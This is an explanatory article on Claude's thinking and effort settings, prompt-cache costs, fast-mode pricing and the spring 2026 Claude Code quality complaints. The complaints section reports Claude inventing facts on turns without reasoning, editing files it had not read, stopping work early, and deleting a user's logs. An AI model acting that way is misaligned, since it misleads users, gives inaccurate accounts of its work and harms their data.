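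On the same day, Anthropic released task budgets in beta. The developer suggests a number of tokens for an entire job, including thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. The model receives a running countdown, so it can start wrapping up before the countdown reaches zero. A task budget is only advisory, but it suits an agent better than the old thinking budget because it covers all of the agent's work.

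In June, Anthropic went further with Fable 5, the first model open to all customers on which developers could not turn thinking off. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists how each model treats the settings:

| Model | Released | Thinking if the request doesn't mention it | Fixed budget | Option to turn thinking off | Default effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Off | Yes | Yes | High |
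| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Off | Yes, but deprecated | Yes | High |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Off | No | Yes | High |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Off | No | Yes | High |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Adaptive | No | No | High |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Adaptive | No | Only at high effort or below | High |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Adaptive | No | No | Medium |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Adaptive | No | No | High |

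These defaults are for the API, and Claude Code can set its own. Anthropic describes thinking on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as "always on", meaning that adaptive mode is always on, but the model can still answer a request without thinking.

A program that doesn't set an effort level runs at high effort on Opus 5 but at medium on Opus 5.5. Developers can easily miss this change because switching models causes no error, but Claude may think less and make fewer tool calls than before.

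### Why changing effort used to lose the cache

The prompt cache works only when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) explains that Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt before the developer's own content. Changing the level therefore changes the beginning of the prompt, and the cached conversation after it no longer matches.

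Anthropic demonstrates this with three requests about the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. The first request stores 3,546 tokens in the cache, and the second, with the same settings, reads all of them back. The third lowers the effort from medium to low. It reads nothing from the cache and stores the same 3,546 tokens again.

In a long coding session, lowering the effort for one easy step can cost more than it saves, because the conversation may have to be stored in the cache again. For a conversation of 118,000 tokens on Opus 4.6, reading from the cache costs about 6 cents, while storing it again costs about 74 cents, or 1.25 times the ordinary input price. The 68-cent difference would pay for 27,000 tokens of output, so the lower effort would have to save at least that many to be worthwhile. Returning to the higher level afterwards could mean paying to store the conversation again.

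In April, Anthropic encouraged Claude Code users to manage their token use by switching effort levels during a task, but did not mention the cache.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released per-message effort in beta for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and the restricted model Mythos 5.1. The developer adds a message with the new level to the end of the conversation instead of changing the setting for the whole request. The new level applies to the turns that follow, and the cached copy still matches because everything before that message stays the same. The feature now also works with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, though not on every cloud platform.

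For the first seven months after Opus 4.6, effort shared a practical weakness with the thinking budget. The model could vary its thinking from one request to the next, but developers had good reason to keep effort at one level. On models without per-message effort, changing the level costs least when the cache is about to become useless anyway, for example when compaction replaces the old conversation with a summary.

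### What more thinking buys

At launch, Anthropic warned that Opus 4.6's deeper thinking could add cost and delay on simple problems, and recommended medium effort to anyone who found the model overthinking. In an independent test, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its Intelligence Index on Opus 4.6 at max effort, and the model used 58 million output tokens, twice the 29 million that Opus 4.5 had used with thinking. The price per token was the same, so the cost of output also doubled, from about $725 to $1,450. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used 130 million output tokens at its xhigh setting.

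More thinking did not help equally with everything. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* and *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* list results for the model with and without thinking:

| Test | Thinking off, high effort | Thinking on, max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 46.5 | 53 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 18.6% | 36.7% |
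| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 84% | 89.6% |
| LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 58.3% | 70.7% |
| Coding Index | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 45.7% | 51.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (agent work in a terminal) | 48.5% | 46.2% |

The version with thinking scored nearly twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam, but only half a point higher on the Coding Index. It scored 2.3 points lower on Terminal-Bench Hard, the test closest to what Claude Code does, though that gap may be chance. Thinking may matter less in a terminal because the agent can learn from the result of each command. The two versions also differ in effort level, so the table cannot separate the effect of thinking from that of effort.

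Effort matters more on harder coding tests. Martin reports that on the 50 hardest tasks in the FrontierCode benchmark, Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at max effort for $19.00. Each percentage point cost about 47 cents at low effort, while each of the 19.4 points added at max cost about 70 cents. But the score at max was 2.7 times as high, which is a good argument for high effort on very difficult code.

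Returns diminished much faster on Humanity's Last Exam. Without tools, Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at low effort for 30 cents a question and about 61% at max for $2.23. Moving up to max from the level just below it raised the cost by 46% and the score by about half a point, which is less than the normal variation between runs. Opus 4.7 did better on the same exam at xhigh than at max, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

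According to Martin, deliberation helps only while there is still evidence to find. If the level is too high, the model keeps going over the evidence it already has, which adds cost and can make the answer worse. It may answer from the first search result when the important one was third, or skip a check it would otherwise have run, if the level is too low. Users are less likely to notice when the level is too low, because the answer still looks complete.

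Some tasks need very little thinking. When Anthropic's cost-reduction tool set Opus 5.5 to low effort for LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, thinking tokens fell by about 84% and accuracy changed by less than a point.

Switching to a newer model can improve results as much as raising effort by several levels. On the coding benchmark CursorBench 3.2, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Cheaper cache reads explain part of the saving, but Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less at Fable 5's prices. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. AI Productivity's *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* reports an even larger jump on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, based on Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8.

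All three comparisons come from Anthropic's own testing or guidance, but they support the same conclusion. Effort lets a developer choose how much of a model's ability to pay for, while a better model gives better results at every effort level. In 2026, a developer whose agent kept failing at a long task could have gained more by waiting for the next release than by raising effort from high to max.

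### The case for a fixed budget

Anthropic still describes fixed budgets as useful for work that needs predictable response times or precise control over the cost of thinking. For example, a shop whose assistant has to answer customers within a few seconds might prefer a fixed budget of about 2,000 thinking tokens per message to letting the model decide how much to think.

Cost is a weaker argument for thinking budgets than it seems, especially for agents. A thinking budget was only a target, and max_tokens sets a strict limit with either a budget or adaptive thinking. Since 27 May 2026, Anthropic has also reported the number of thinking tokens in each response, so developers can measure what a given effort level costs on average. None of these settings limits the total cost of a long job, because even max_tokens applies to each request separately. A job of 50 requests with a limit of 16,000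 tokens each could produce 800,000 tokens of output. Developers who need a firm limit have to cap spending for the whole session.

A thinking budget had the advantage of reserving space for the answer. At high effort and above, a model using adaptive thinking may think so much that it reaches max_tokens before it finishes replying. Anthropic advises developers to raise the limit, which increases the maximum possible cost, or lower the effort, which also reduces thinking on all other requests.

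The strongest reason to want a budget is that it guarantees some thinking. AWS's guide states that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget, but gives no figures. Even if that is true on average, the model can still think too little about one request and get it wrong. A developer working on software that calculates drug doses might gladly pay for unnecessary thinking on 99 easy changes to make sure the model thinks about the one difficult change.

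Even when the model is guaranteed to think, it may not think enough. In the rare crash example, it thought for 8,000 tokens and still failed. On Opus 4.6, the guarantee also ended at the first tool call, so it was of little use to a coding agent and more useful to a program that asks single questions. On current models, developers can raise the effort level or ask Claude to think carefully, but they cannot require it to. Opus 4.6 was the last Opus model to offer both methods, and after users reported skipped thinking that spring, some had reason to want the old method back.

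## Did less thinking make Claude Code worse in spring 2026?

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic eventually blamed three changes it had made to the product in those months, one of which made Claude think less. But the most detailed complaint dated the decline to February, when adaptive thinking became the default. Anthropic did not mention adaptive thinking in its explanation.

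### What one programmer's logs showed

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a public bug report on GitHub, saying that Claude Code had been unusable for complex engineering since its February updates. The report drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The analysis behind it used the logs of another programmer, Ben Vanik. Claude wrote the text, and Vanik published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* under the user name benvanik (2026).

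The analysis covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of thinking from 30 January to 1 April. Its main finding is that Claude read less code before changing it:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
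| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the first period, Claude usually read related files and tests before editing. Later it often opened only the file it was about to change. Sometimes it inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it.

The second row of the table probably makes the problem look worse than it was. According to its 1 April changelog, Anthropic stopped requiring Claude to open a file with the reading tool before editing it if Claude had already viewed the file another way. Many of the earlier edits must therefore have been to files Claude had read at some point in the session, but not recently.

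Vanik also wrote a hook that stopped Claude from ending its turn with phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?" It fired 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and never before then. The lack of earlier hits is weak evidence that Claude's behavior changed, because Vanik added each phrase after Claude had used it in a real session.

### How the analysis estimated hidden thinking

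Until 4 March, Vanik's logs included the text of Claude's thinking. That text was missing from 1.5% of thinking blocks on 5 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them by 12 March. Those blocks contained only a signature, a long string of characters. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that the signature contains Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and that only Anthropic has the key.

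In the 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, its length and the signature's length had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The analysis used signature length to estimate how much Claude had thought in the other blocks. For example, a signature of 1,560 characters implied about 590 characters of thinking.

By this method, the median thinking block was about 2,200 characters long between 30 January and 8 February. It fell by 67%, to 720 characters, in late February and was about 600 after 12 March.

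The March estimate is weaker because nobody outside Anthropic could check it. Claude Code changed what it requested from the API when the text disappeared, and the relationship between text and signature may have changed too. The February estimate doesn't have this problem, since the text was still visible. But McCanna points out that the visible text is only a summary, so 2,200 characters was not the full length of Claude's reasoning.

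The median is also a poor measure of total thinking. Adaptive thinking lets Claude think between tool calls, which can replace one long block with several short ones. If Claude went from thinking for 2,100 characters before starting work to thinking for 700 characters at three separate points, the median would fall by two-thirds while the total stayed the same. The median also doesn't reflect how often Claude skipped thinking, because a turn with no thinking has no block to measure.

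### Cherny's first reply

Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team answered on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the thinking text had no effect on the thinking itself. Hiding it saved time because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries, and users could turn the summaries back on. He suspected that Claude, when it analysed the logs, had wrongly taken the missing text as evidence of less thinking.

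That could have affected the analysis of March, but the text was still there in February. Cherny pointed to two settings to explain the February fall. Adaptive thinking had become the default in Claude Code on 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, and medium effort had become the default on 3 March. He described medium as the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users, and told users who wanted more thinking to select high effort.

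Only adaptive thinking could have contributed to a fall in late February, because the change to medium effort came afterwards. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking tends to work better than fixed budgets "across the board", but he gave no figures.

### Invented facts on turns without thinking

Other users in the discussion said Claude was rushing even at high effort. Cherny asked for examples, and one user supplied five sessions. Cherny reported that Claude Code had sent every request in them at high effort, so the new default had not caused the problem. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts: the version of an API from the payments company Stripe, part of the identifier of a saved code change, and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

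Cherny attributed the failures to adaptive thinking allotting too little reasoning to certain turns. This contradicted the AWS guide, which said that Claude always thinks when effort is set to high. Adaptive thinking could plausibly cause such failures. A question about a version number looks easy, so the model may answer from memory when it should look the number up.

Five sessions from one dissatisfied user cannot show how common the problem was. Cherny also didn't say how many turns without reasoning went well, and most of those turns may have been routine and needed no reasoning. Blaming the lack of thinking would require evidence that errors were more frequent on those turns than on similar turns with thinking.

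As a temporary fix, Cherny suggested a setting called CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING, which brought back a fixed thinking budget. The user who had supplied the sessions still got poor results with it, but another said it made a huge difference. In the discussion after Cherny's first reply, Vanik wrote that thinking had remained shallow in his own sessions with adaptive thinking off and effort at max. If so, the two settings Cherny had named can't fully explain what Vanik saw, though Vanik didn't say which of the logged sessions had used them.

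### Anthropic's three causes

On 23 April, Anthropic published its findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributed the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
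| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 |

All three changes were in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic found no fault in the API. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent.

#### Lower default effort

Anthropic lowered the default because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude seemed less capable. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium. The company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

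Anthropic's release notes show that on 7 April it restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers and people who paid through the API or a cloud provider. It announced the return to high effort for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans about two weeks later, in its notes for the week of 20 April. Opus 4.7 had its own default, xhigh.

#### The bug that deleted reasoning

Claude's earlier thinking normally stays in the conversation, so Claude can see on later turns why it made each change. Anthropic wanted to remove some of this thinking when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the conversation has left the prompt cache, so Anthropic has to process all of it again. Deleting old thinking once would make that request smaller and cheaper. Claude Code would then go back to keeping all new thinking.

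Instead, it repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer returns from a long lunch and asks Claude to continue working on some payment code. On the first turn, Claude realizes it must not change a certain settings file because another program depends on it. On the second turn, it thinks about something else. On the third, Claude Code sends only the most recent block of thinking, so Claude can see its edits but no longer has its reason for avoiding the settings file, and it may change the file.

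The problem was worse when the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool. Claude Code treated the message as a new turn and deleted even the reasoning for the work in progress. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the prompt cache. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses caused some users to reach their usage limits sooner than expected.

In this case Claude was still thinking but kept losing the results. The bug got past human reviewers, automated tests and Anthropic's staff, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. When Anthropic later ran its Code Review tool on the faulty change and gave it all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

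Anthropic described leaving a session idle for over an hour as rare. Several commenters in the Hacker News thread *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* disagreed and said they often left sessions for hours or days. The bug would have been hard to avoid for anyone who ran long tasks and returned to check the results.

#### The instruction to be brief

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) noted that users had been complaining about Opus 4.6 for weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more.

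Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the limit on words. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from Claude Code's instructions to measure the effect of each. In one test, the limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it after four days. The limit applied to visible text, not thinking, but a model may also use the text between tool calls to work through a problem.

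### Do the dates fit?

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match Anthropic's three causes, but notes that the account does not verify every claim in the analysis. The symptoms do match, but the dates fit poorly. Vanik's logs already show only about three reads per edit in the weeks of 16 and 23 February, so roughly three-quarters of the total fall from 6.6 to 2.0 happened before Anthropic lowered the default effort. More than 90% of the estimated fall in thinking had also happened by then. The bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs, and the instruction to be brief came after they end.

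Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. It became the default on 9 February, the day after the analysis's baseline for thinking ends. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so six of the baseline's ten days came before the new model. A fall in thinking after 8 February could reflect adaptive thinking, a difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, or both.

Vanik's work also changed. He went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in March. He wrote about as many prompts in each month, but API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The percentages in the analysis imply only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with nearly 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Reads per edit also depend on the task, because building something new requires less reading than repairing old code. The ratio had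 already dropped from 21.8 in the first week of the logs to 6.3 in the second, before adaptive thinking became the default.

Vanik had planned to show what Claude was like before the decline, but Claude had deleted most of his January logs. The analysis also overvalued March's usage, at $42,121, because it used prices three times as high as those of Opus 4.6. At the correct prices, the figure would be about $14,000.

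### Was Anthropic saving computing power?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was cutting back on thinking because it was short of computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline after weeks*, quotes the company as saying that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Anthropic denied that it deliberately degrades its models, but acknowledged that medium effort helped users' limits last longer and that it had written the faulty deletion code to reduce the cost of resuming a session. Saving resources was part of the motive for two of the changes, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic secretly limited thinking.

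Vanik believed there was such a limit, and that it varied with demand. In his analysis, the median estimate after 8 March was 589 characters during Pacific working hours and 485 in the evening and at night. That is the opposite of what we would expect if heavy daytime use left less thinking for each person. The explanation in his analysis was still demand, based on low points at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. The differences between hours were large, but they are weak evidence of rationing because we don't know what Claude was working on at those times.

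Other outside measurements are inconclusive. Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team tracked defects, security problems and task completion and measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but that figure doesn't show what caused the drop. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. This test shows a long-standing weakness rather than a sudden decline.

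Users' logs are good evidence that something changed, because they record what Claude read and edited and how often a person had to step in. But they can't show the cause when the model, its settings and the user's work all change within a few weeks. Anthropic's records can show the effort level and amount of reasoning on each turn, so Cherny's comment about five sessions is more informative about adaptive thinking than Vanik's thousands of sessions.

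Less thinking probably made Claude Code worse from March, since Anthropic's tests found a small loss at medium effort and users noticed one. Adaptive thinking may also have made it worse from February, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### What happened to the investigation

Cherny had said that his team and the people responsible for the model were investigating the turns without reasoning. Anthropic did not include any findings in the account it published about two weeks later, and it does not appear to have published any since. It may have left the subject out because the account was about changes that made Claude Code worse after the launch of Opus 4.6. Adaptive thinking arrived with that model and is designed to skip reasoning on some turns.

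Complaints continued with Opus 4.7. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.7 Adaptive Thinking Criticism Spurs Fixes* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick criticised its adaptive thinking for putting too little effort into tasks outside mathematics and programming, and a Claude product manager replied that Anthropic was exploring fixes. After the April account appeared, a commenter on Hacker News wrote that Opus 4.7 still stopped reasoning after a few turns in Claude's chat app, even when told to continue.

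A proper test would run Opus 4.6 on the same tasks at the same effort level, with adaptive thinking on in half the runs and off in the others, and count errors and thinking tokens. Vanik had asked Anthropic to report thinking token counts, and the company began to do so in late May. The same test is not possible on newer models because, according to NUILab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits*, the setting Cherny recommended has no effect on Opus 4.7 or later.

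## What does fast mode buy for its price?

Fast mode shortens the wait for Claude's responses without reducing how much it thinks, at a higher price per token. Anthropic also made Claude quicker in March when it lowered Claude Code's default effort, but it did so by having Claude think less.

### The same model, served faster

Anthropic advertises that fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. These include thinking and tool calls as well as visible text. Anthropic doesn't promise a shorter wait for the first token, during which the model processes the conversation.

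"Up to 2.5 times" is also not a guaranteed minimum. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) contrasts fast modes with priority tiers, where a provider commits to a more definite speed, such as at least 50 tokens per second 99% of the time.

Anthropic has not disclosed how fast mode works. Goedecke guesses in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* that Anthropic uses smaller batches. A chip has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) from memory to produce a token. This is slow, so providers process many conversations together in a batch and produce one token for each per reading. A larger batch produces more tokens in total, but each step takes longer, so every user waits longer.

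Suppose reading the weights takes 4 milliseconds and each conversation adds 0.2. With 60 conversations, a step takes 16 milliseconds, so each user gets about 62 tokens per second and the chip produces 3,750 in all. With 12 conversations, a step takes 6.4 milliseconds. Each user gets about 156 tokens per second, 2.5 times as many, but the chip produces only 1,875, so each token costs the provider twice as much. These numbers are invented, and real chips would give a different ratio, but they show why a provider would charge more for speed.

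One of Goedecke's readers suggested speculative decoding instead. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. General Compute, which sells model hosting, recommends a small model 10 to 30 times smaller than the large one. If the small model guesses five tokens and the large model accepts the first three, the user gets those three in about the time it normally takes to get one. The large model's work on the rejected tokens is wasted, so guessing further ahead uses more computing power. Goedecke considers this explanation possible but expects that the big labs already use the technique at normal speed.

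Both methods can leave output quality unchanged, so Anthropic's statement that quality stays the same doesn't favour either explanation. Anthropic could also be combining them or using newer hardware.

### How much time it saves

Fast mode speeds up only the model's writing. Suppose a turn takes 60 seconds, with 40 spent writing and 20 spent running tools and waiting for the first token. At 2.5 times the speed, the writing takes 16 seconds and the rest still takes 20, so the whole turn takes 36 seconds, which is about 1.7 times as fast.

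The gain depends on how much of the turn is writing:

| Share of the turn spent writing | Length of a 60-second turn in fast mode | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 seconds | 2.2 times |
| 67% | 36 seconds | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 42 seconds | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 51 seconds | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 56 seconds | 1.1 times |

Claude spends most of its time writing when it drafts a new module, rewrites a long file, produces documentation or thinks through a design, but most of the time goes to tests and builds when it compiles a large program, runs a slow test suite or installs packages. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the model wrote about 42 tokens per second on Anthropic's API at standard speed. At that rate, 3,000 tokens of code take 72 seconds, and fast mode could save 43 of them. A 100-token command that starts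 the tests takes 2.4 seconds, and fast mode saves less than 1.5 seconds, no matter how long the tests run.

A test of OpenAI's equivalent shows the same effect over a whole job. In WorkOS's *When your Codex allowance runs out, use an API key* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol worked on a long programming task four times at each speed. OpenAI advertised up to 2.5 times the speed, but the median time fell from 1,544 seconds to 1,052, making the job only 1.47 times as fast. If the model really wrote 2.5 times faster, writing took up about 53% of the original time. Alternatively, writing may have sped up by less than advertised. The estimated cost rose from $10.73 to $20.36, or about $1.17 for each minute saved.

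### What it cost at launch

On Opus 4.6, fast mode cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard price. Anthropic halved this until the end of 16 February. Prompts above 200,000 tokens cost more, and Willison calculated that their rates would be $60 and $225 once the discount ended. By June, Anthropic was charging the same fast-mode price across the whole million-token window.

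GitHub charged for fast mode in Copilot through its own system of premium requests. After the promotional period, each fast request to Opus 4.6 counted as 30 premium requests.

Turning on fast mode partway through a conversation adds another cost. Fast and standard speed keep separate prompt caches, so Anthropic has to process the whole conversation again at the fast input price. For a 150,000-token conversation, that costs $4.50 on Opus 4.6, compared with about 8 cents to read the same text from the standard cache. Anthropic advises users to turn fast mode on at the start of a session, when there is little to reprocess.

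Later turns in fast mode can use fast mode's own cache, but they still cost more than turns at standard speed. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the cache discount applies to the fast price. Cached tokens are billed at a tenth of $30 per million, so reading 150,000 of them costs 45 cents per turn instead of about 8.

Fast mode speeds up only output, but its higher price applies to input as well. The earlier example, a 50-turn session with 500 tokens of output per turn, costs about $2.90 on Opus 4.6 at standard speed and $17.30 in fast mode, assuming the cache never misses and excluding storage. Output makes up about a fifth of either bill. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured, fast mode would save about six minutes of generation time, at an extra cost of $2.40 per minute saved.

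Actual use had an even higher share of input tokens. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, lists a day when its users sent 353 million tokens to Opus 4.6 in fast mode and received 4.87 million. Even if every input token had come from the cache, input would have cost about $1,060 and output about $730.

### Billing and limits

Claude subscriptions don't include fast mode. Subscribers pay for it with usage credits, which cover spending beyond their plan, and are charged from the first fast token even if they have allowance left. In the Hacker News thread *Speed up responses with fast mode*, posted by surprisetalk, a user who paid $200 a month called this "ridiculous". Others pointed out that Anthropic was giving subscribers $50 in credit at the time. At full price, $50 would buy about 333,000 output tokens, not counting the cost of input.

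On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic leaves fast mode off until an organisation owner enables it. Claude Code normally keeps the setting from one session to the next, so a user could leave fast mode on by accident. Organisations can make every session start at standard speed instead.

Fast mode also has its own rate limits. When a user reaches one, Claude Code falls back to standard speed and prices, turns the fast-mode icon grey, and returns to fast mode after a cooldown. If the user runs out of credits, Claude Code retries at standard speed and, in an interactive session, turns fast mode off. Developers who call the API directly get an error and have to program the fallback themselves.

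The fallback can cost money because it switches the session to a different cache. Suppose a developer starts a session in fast mode on Opus 5.5 and reaches the limit with 150,000 tokens of conversation. The standard cache is empty, so reading the conversation for the next request costs 60 cents instead of 6. In June, Anthropic's guide said users would pay to reread a conversation only once, however often they switched. The November guide says they may pay to reread some or all of it at each later switch, including switches Claude Code makes automatically.

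### How the price has changed

Anthropic cut the price by two-thirds when it released Opus 4.8 in May. In Anthropic's announcement, fast mode cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the model's standard price. Every later model with fast mode has kept the same ratio:

| Model | Fast price per million tokens (input / output) | Multiple of standard price | Status in late 2026 |
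|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $30 / $150 | 6 | No longer offered |
| Opus 4.7 | $30 / $150 | 6 | Ended 24 July |
| Opus 4.8 | $10 / $50 | 2 | End date 30 November |
| Opus 5 | $10 / $50 | 2 | Research preview |
| Opus 5.5 | $8 / $40 | 2 | Generally available |
| Fable 5.2 | $16 / $80 | 2 | Generally available |

When Opus 4.8 came out, Anthropic announced that it would remove fast mode from Opus 4.6 about 30 days later. A program that still requests fast mode on Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's own API gets a normal answer at standard speed. The only sign of the change is a response field that reads "standard", so a developer may not notice. On Opus 4.7, the same request produces an error.

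Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry now also offer fast mode for some models, but Amazon Bedrock does not, according to *快速模式*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's developer guide.

The 50-turn example costs about $1.64 on Opus 5.5 at standard speed and $3.28 in fast mode, so the premium has fallen from $14.40 to $1.64. But Opus 5.5 is already quicker at standard speed, so fast mode has less time to save.

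### What outsiders have measured

*Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, from the hosting company Vercel, reports speeds from live traffic through the company's gateway, which connects programs to many models. Opus 5 in fast mode produced a median of 263 tokens per second, with one second to the first token. Vercel had earlier measured 305 tokens per second, with 2.6 seconds to the first token.

Vercel's page has no standard-speed reading for Opus 5, so these readings don't test the 2.5-times figure. At standard speed on the same gateway, Vercel measured 88 tokens per second for Opus 4.8 in June and later listed 132 for a model whose price and release date match Opus 5.5's. Opus 5 in fast mode was three times as fast as the older model and twice as fast as the newer one. These ratios make 2.5 times plausible, but a proper test would send the same requests to one model at both speeds.

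Standard speed has also improved quickly. Multiplying Artificial Analysis's 42 tokens per second by 2.5 gives 105 for Opus 4.6 in fast mode, while Goedecke's rougher estimate was 170. Opus 5.5 runs at about 132 at standard speed, between those two figures, and costs less than a seventh as much per token. Tokens per second may slightly overstate the newer model's speed, because Kan and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 can split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than Opus 4.6, and later models may do the same. Even so, someone who paid for fast mode in February could get roughly the same speed from a better model by autumn without paying extra for it.

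### Rival fast tiers

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it introduced on 12 February and said could produce 1,000 tokens per second. Spark was faster than Claude's fast mode because it was a smaller model running on very large chips from Cerebras. Goedecke found that Spark got confused and made tool-use mistakes that the full model would not have made.

OpenAI now also sells faster versions of its full models. Its fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the standard price, the same terms as Anthropic's. At a promotional rate, it costs the same as Opus 5.5 in fast mode, $8 and $40. Unlike Anthropic's, it shares its rate limits with standard requests.

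Fast mode is worse value for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI's *Speed* describes a mode that is 1.5 times faster and uses credits 2.5 times as quickly on GPT-5.5. That speedup is hard to judge without knowing the baseline speed. WorkOS found that this mode, with GPT-5.6 Sol, was only about as fast as OpenAI's API at standard speed, at almost three times the estimated cost.

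In August, OpenAI previewed a much faster tier, Ultrafast, which also runs on Cerebras chips. *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview* (Vaughan, 2026) reports up to 14 times the standard speed, or 750 tokens per second, for the full GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI now offers an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Even at 14 times the speed, the 60-second turn would take about 23 seconds, because the tools and the wait for the first token take 20, so speeding up the tests would then help more than speeding up the model further.

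There is little evidence on whether faster serving harms quality. In a small test of GPT-5.6 Sol by the software company Lansweeper, fast mode scored slightly higher than standard mode through a subscription and slightly lower through the API. With only five runs, these differences were too small to mean anything. No comparable test has settled the question for Claude, but the likely methods of serving it faster need not reduce quality.

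### Is it worth paying for?

Anthropic recommends fast mode for rapid changes to code, live debugging and urgent deadlines, and standard speed for long unattended jobs. Vercel also recommends fast mode for agents that make many tool calls in a row, because the time saved adds up. That time is worth paying for only if somebody is waiting for the result. For work outside Claude Code that can wait, Anthropic's Batch API costs half the standard price, so the same tokens on Opus 5.5 cost a quarter of what they would in fast mode. Lowering the effort level saves both time and money but may produce worse answers on hard problems.

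The best evidence that some programmers value the speed is that they paid six times the price for it. Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in April that many of the firm's engineers were reluctant to move from Opus 4.6 to the slightly better Opus 4.7, which did not yet have fast mode. The engineers said the extra speed helped them reach a "flow state", and Willison argued similarly for OpenAI's Spark. Kan and colleagues thought Opus 4.6's fast mode was the only product of its kind to have gained significant use. But SemiAnalysis is just one heavy user of AI, and its engineers' preference doesn't show that they finished more work.

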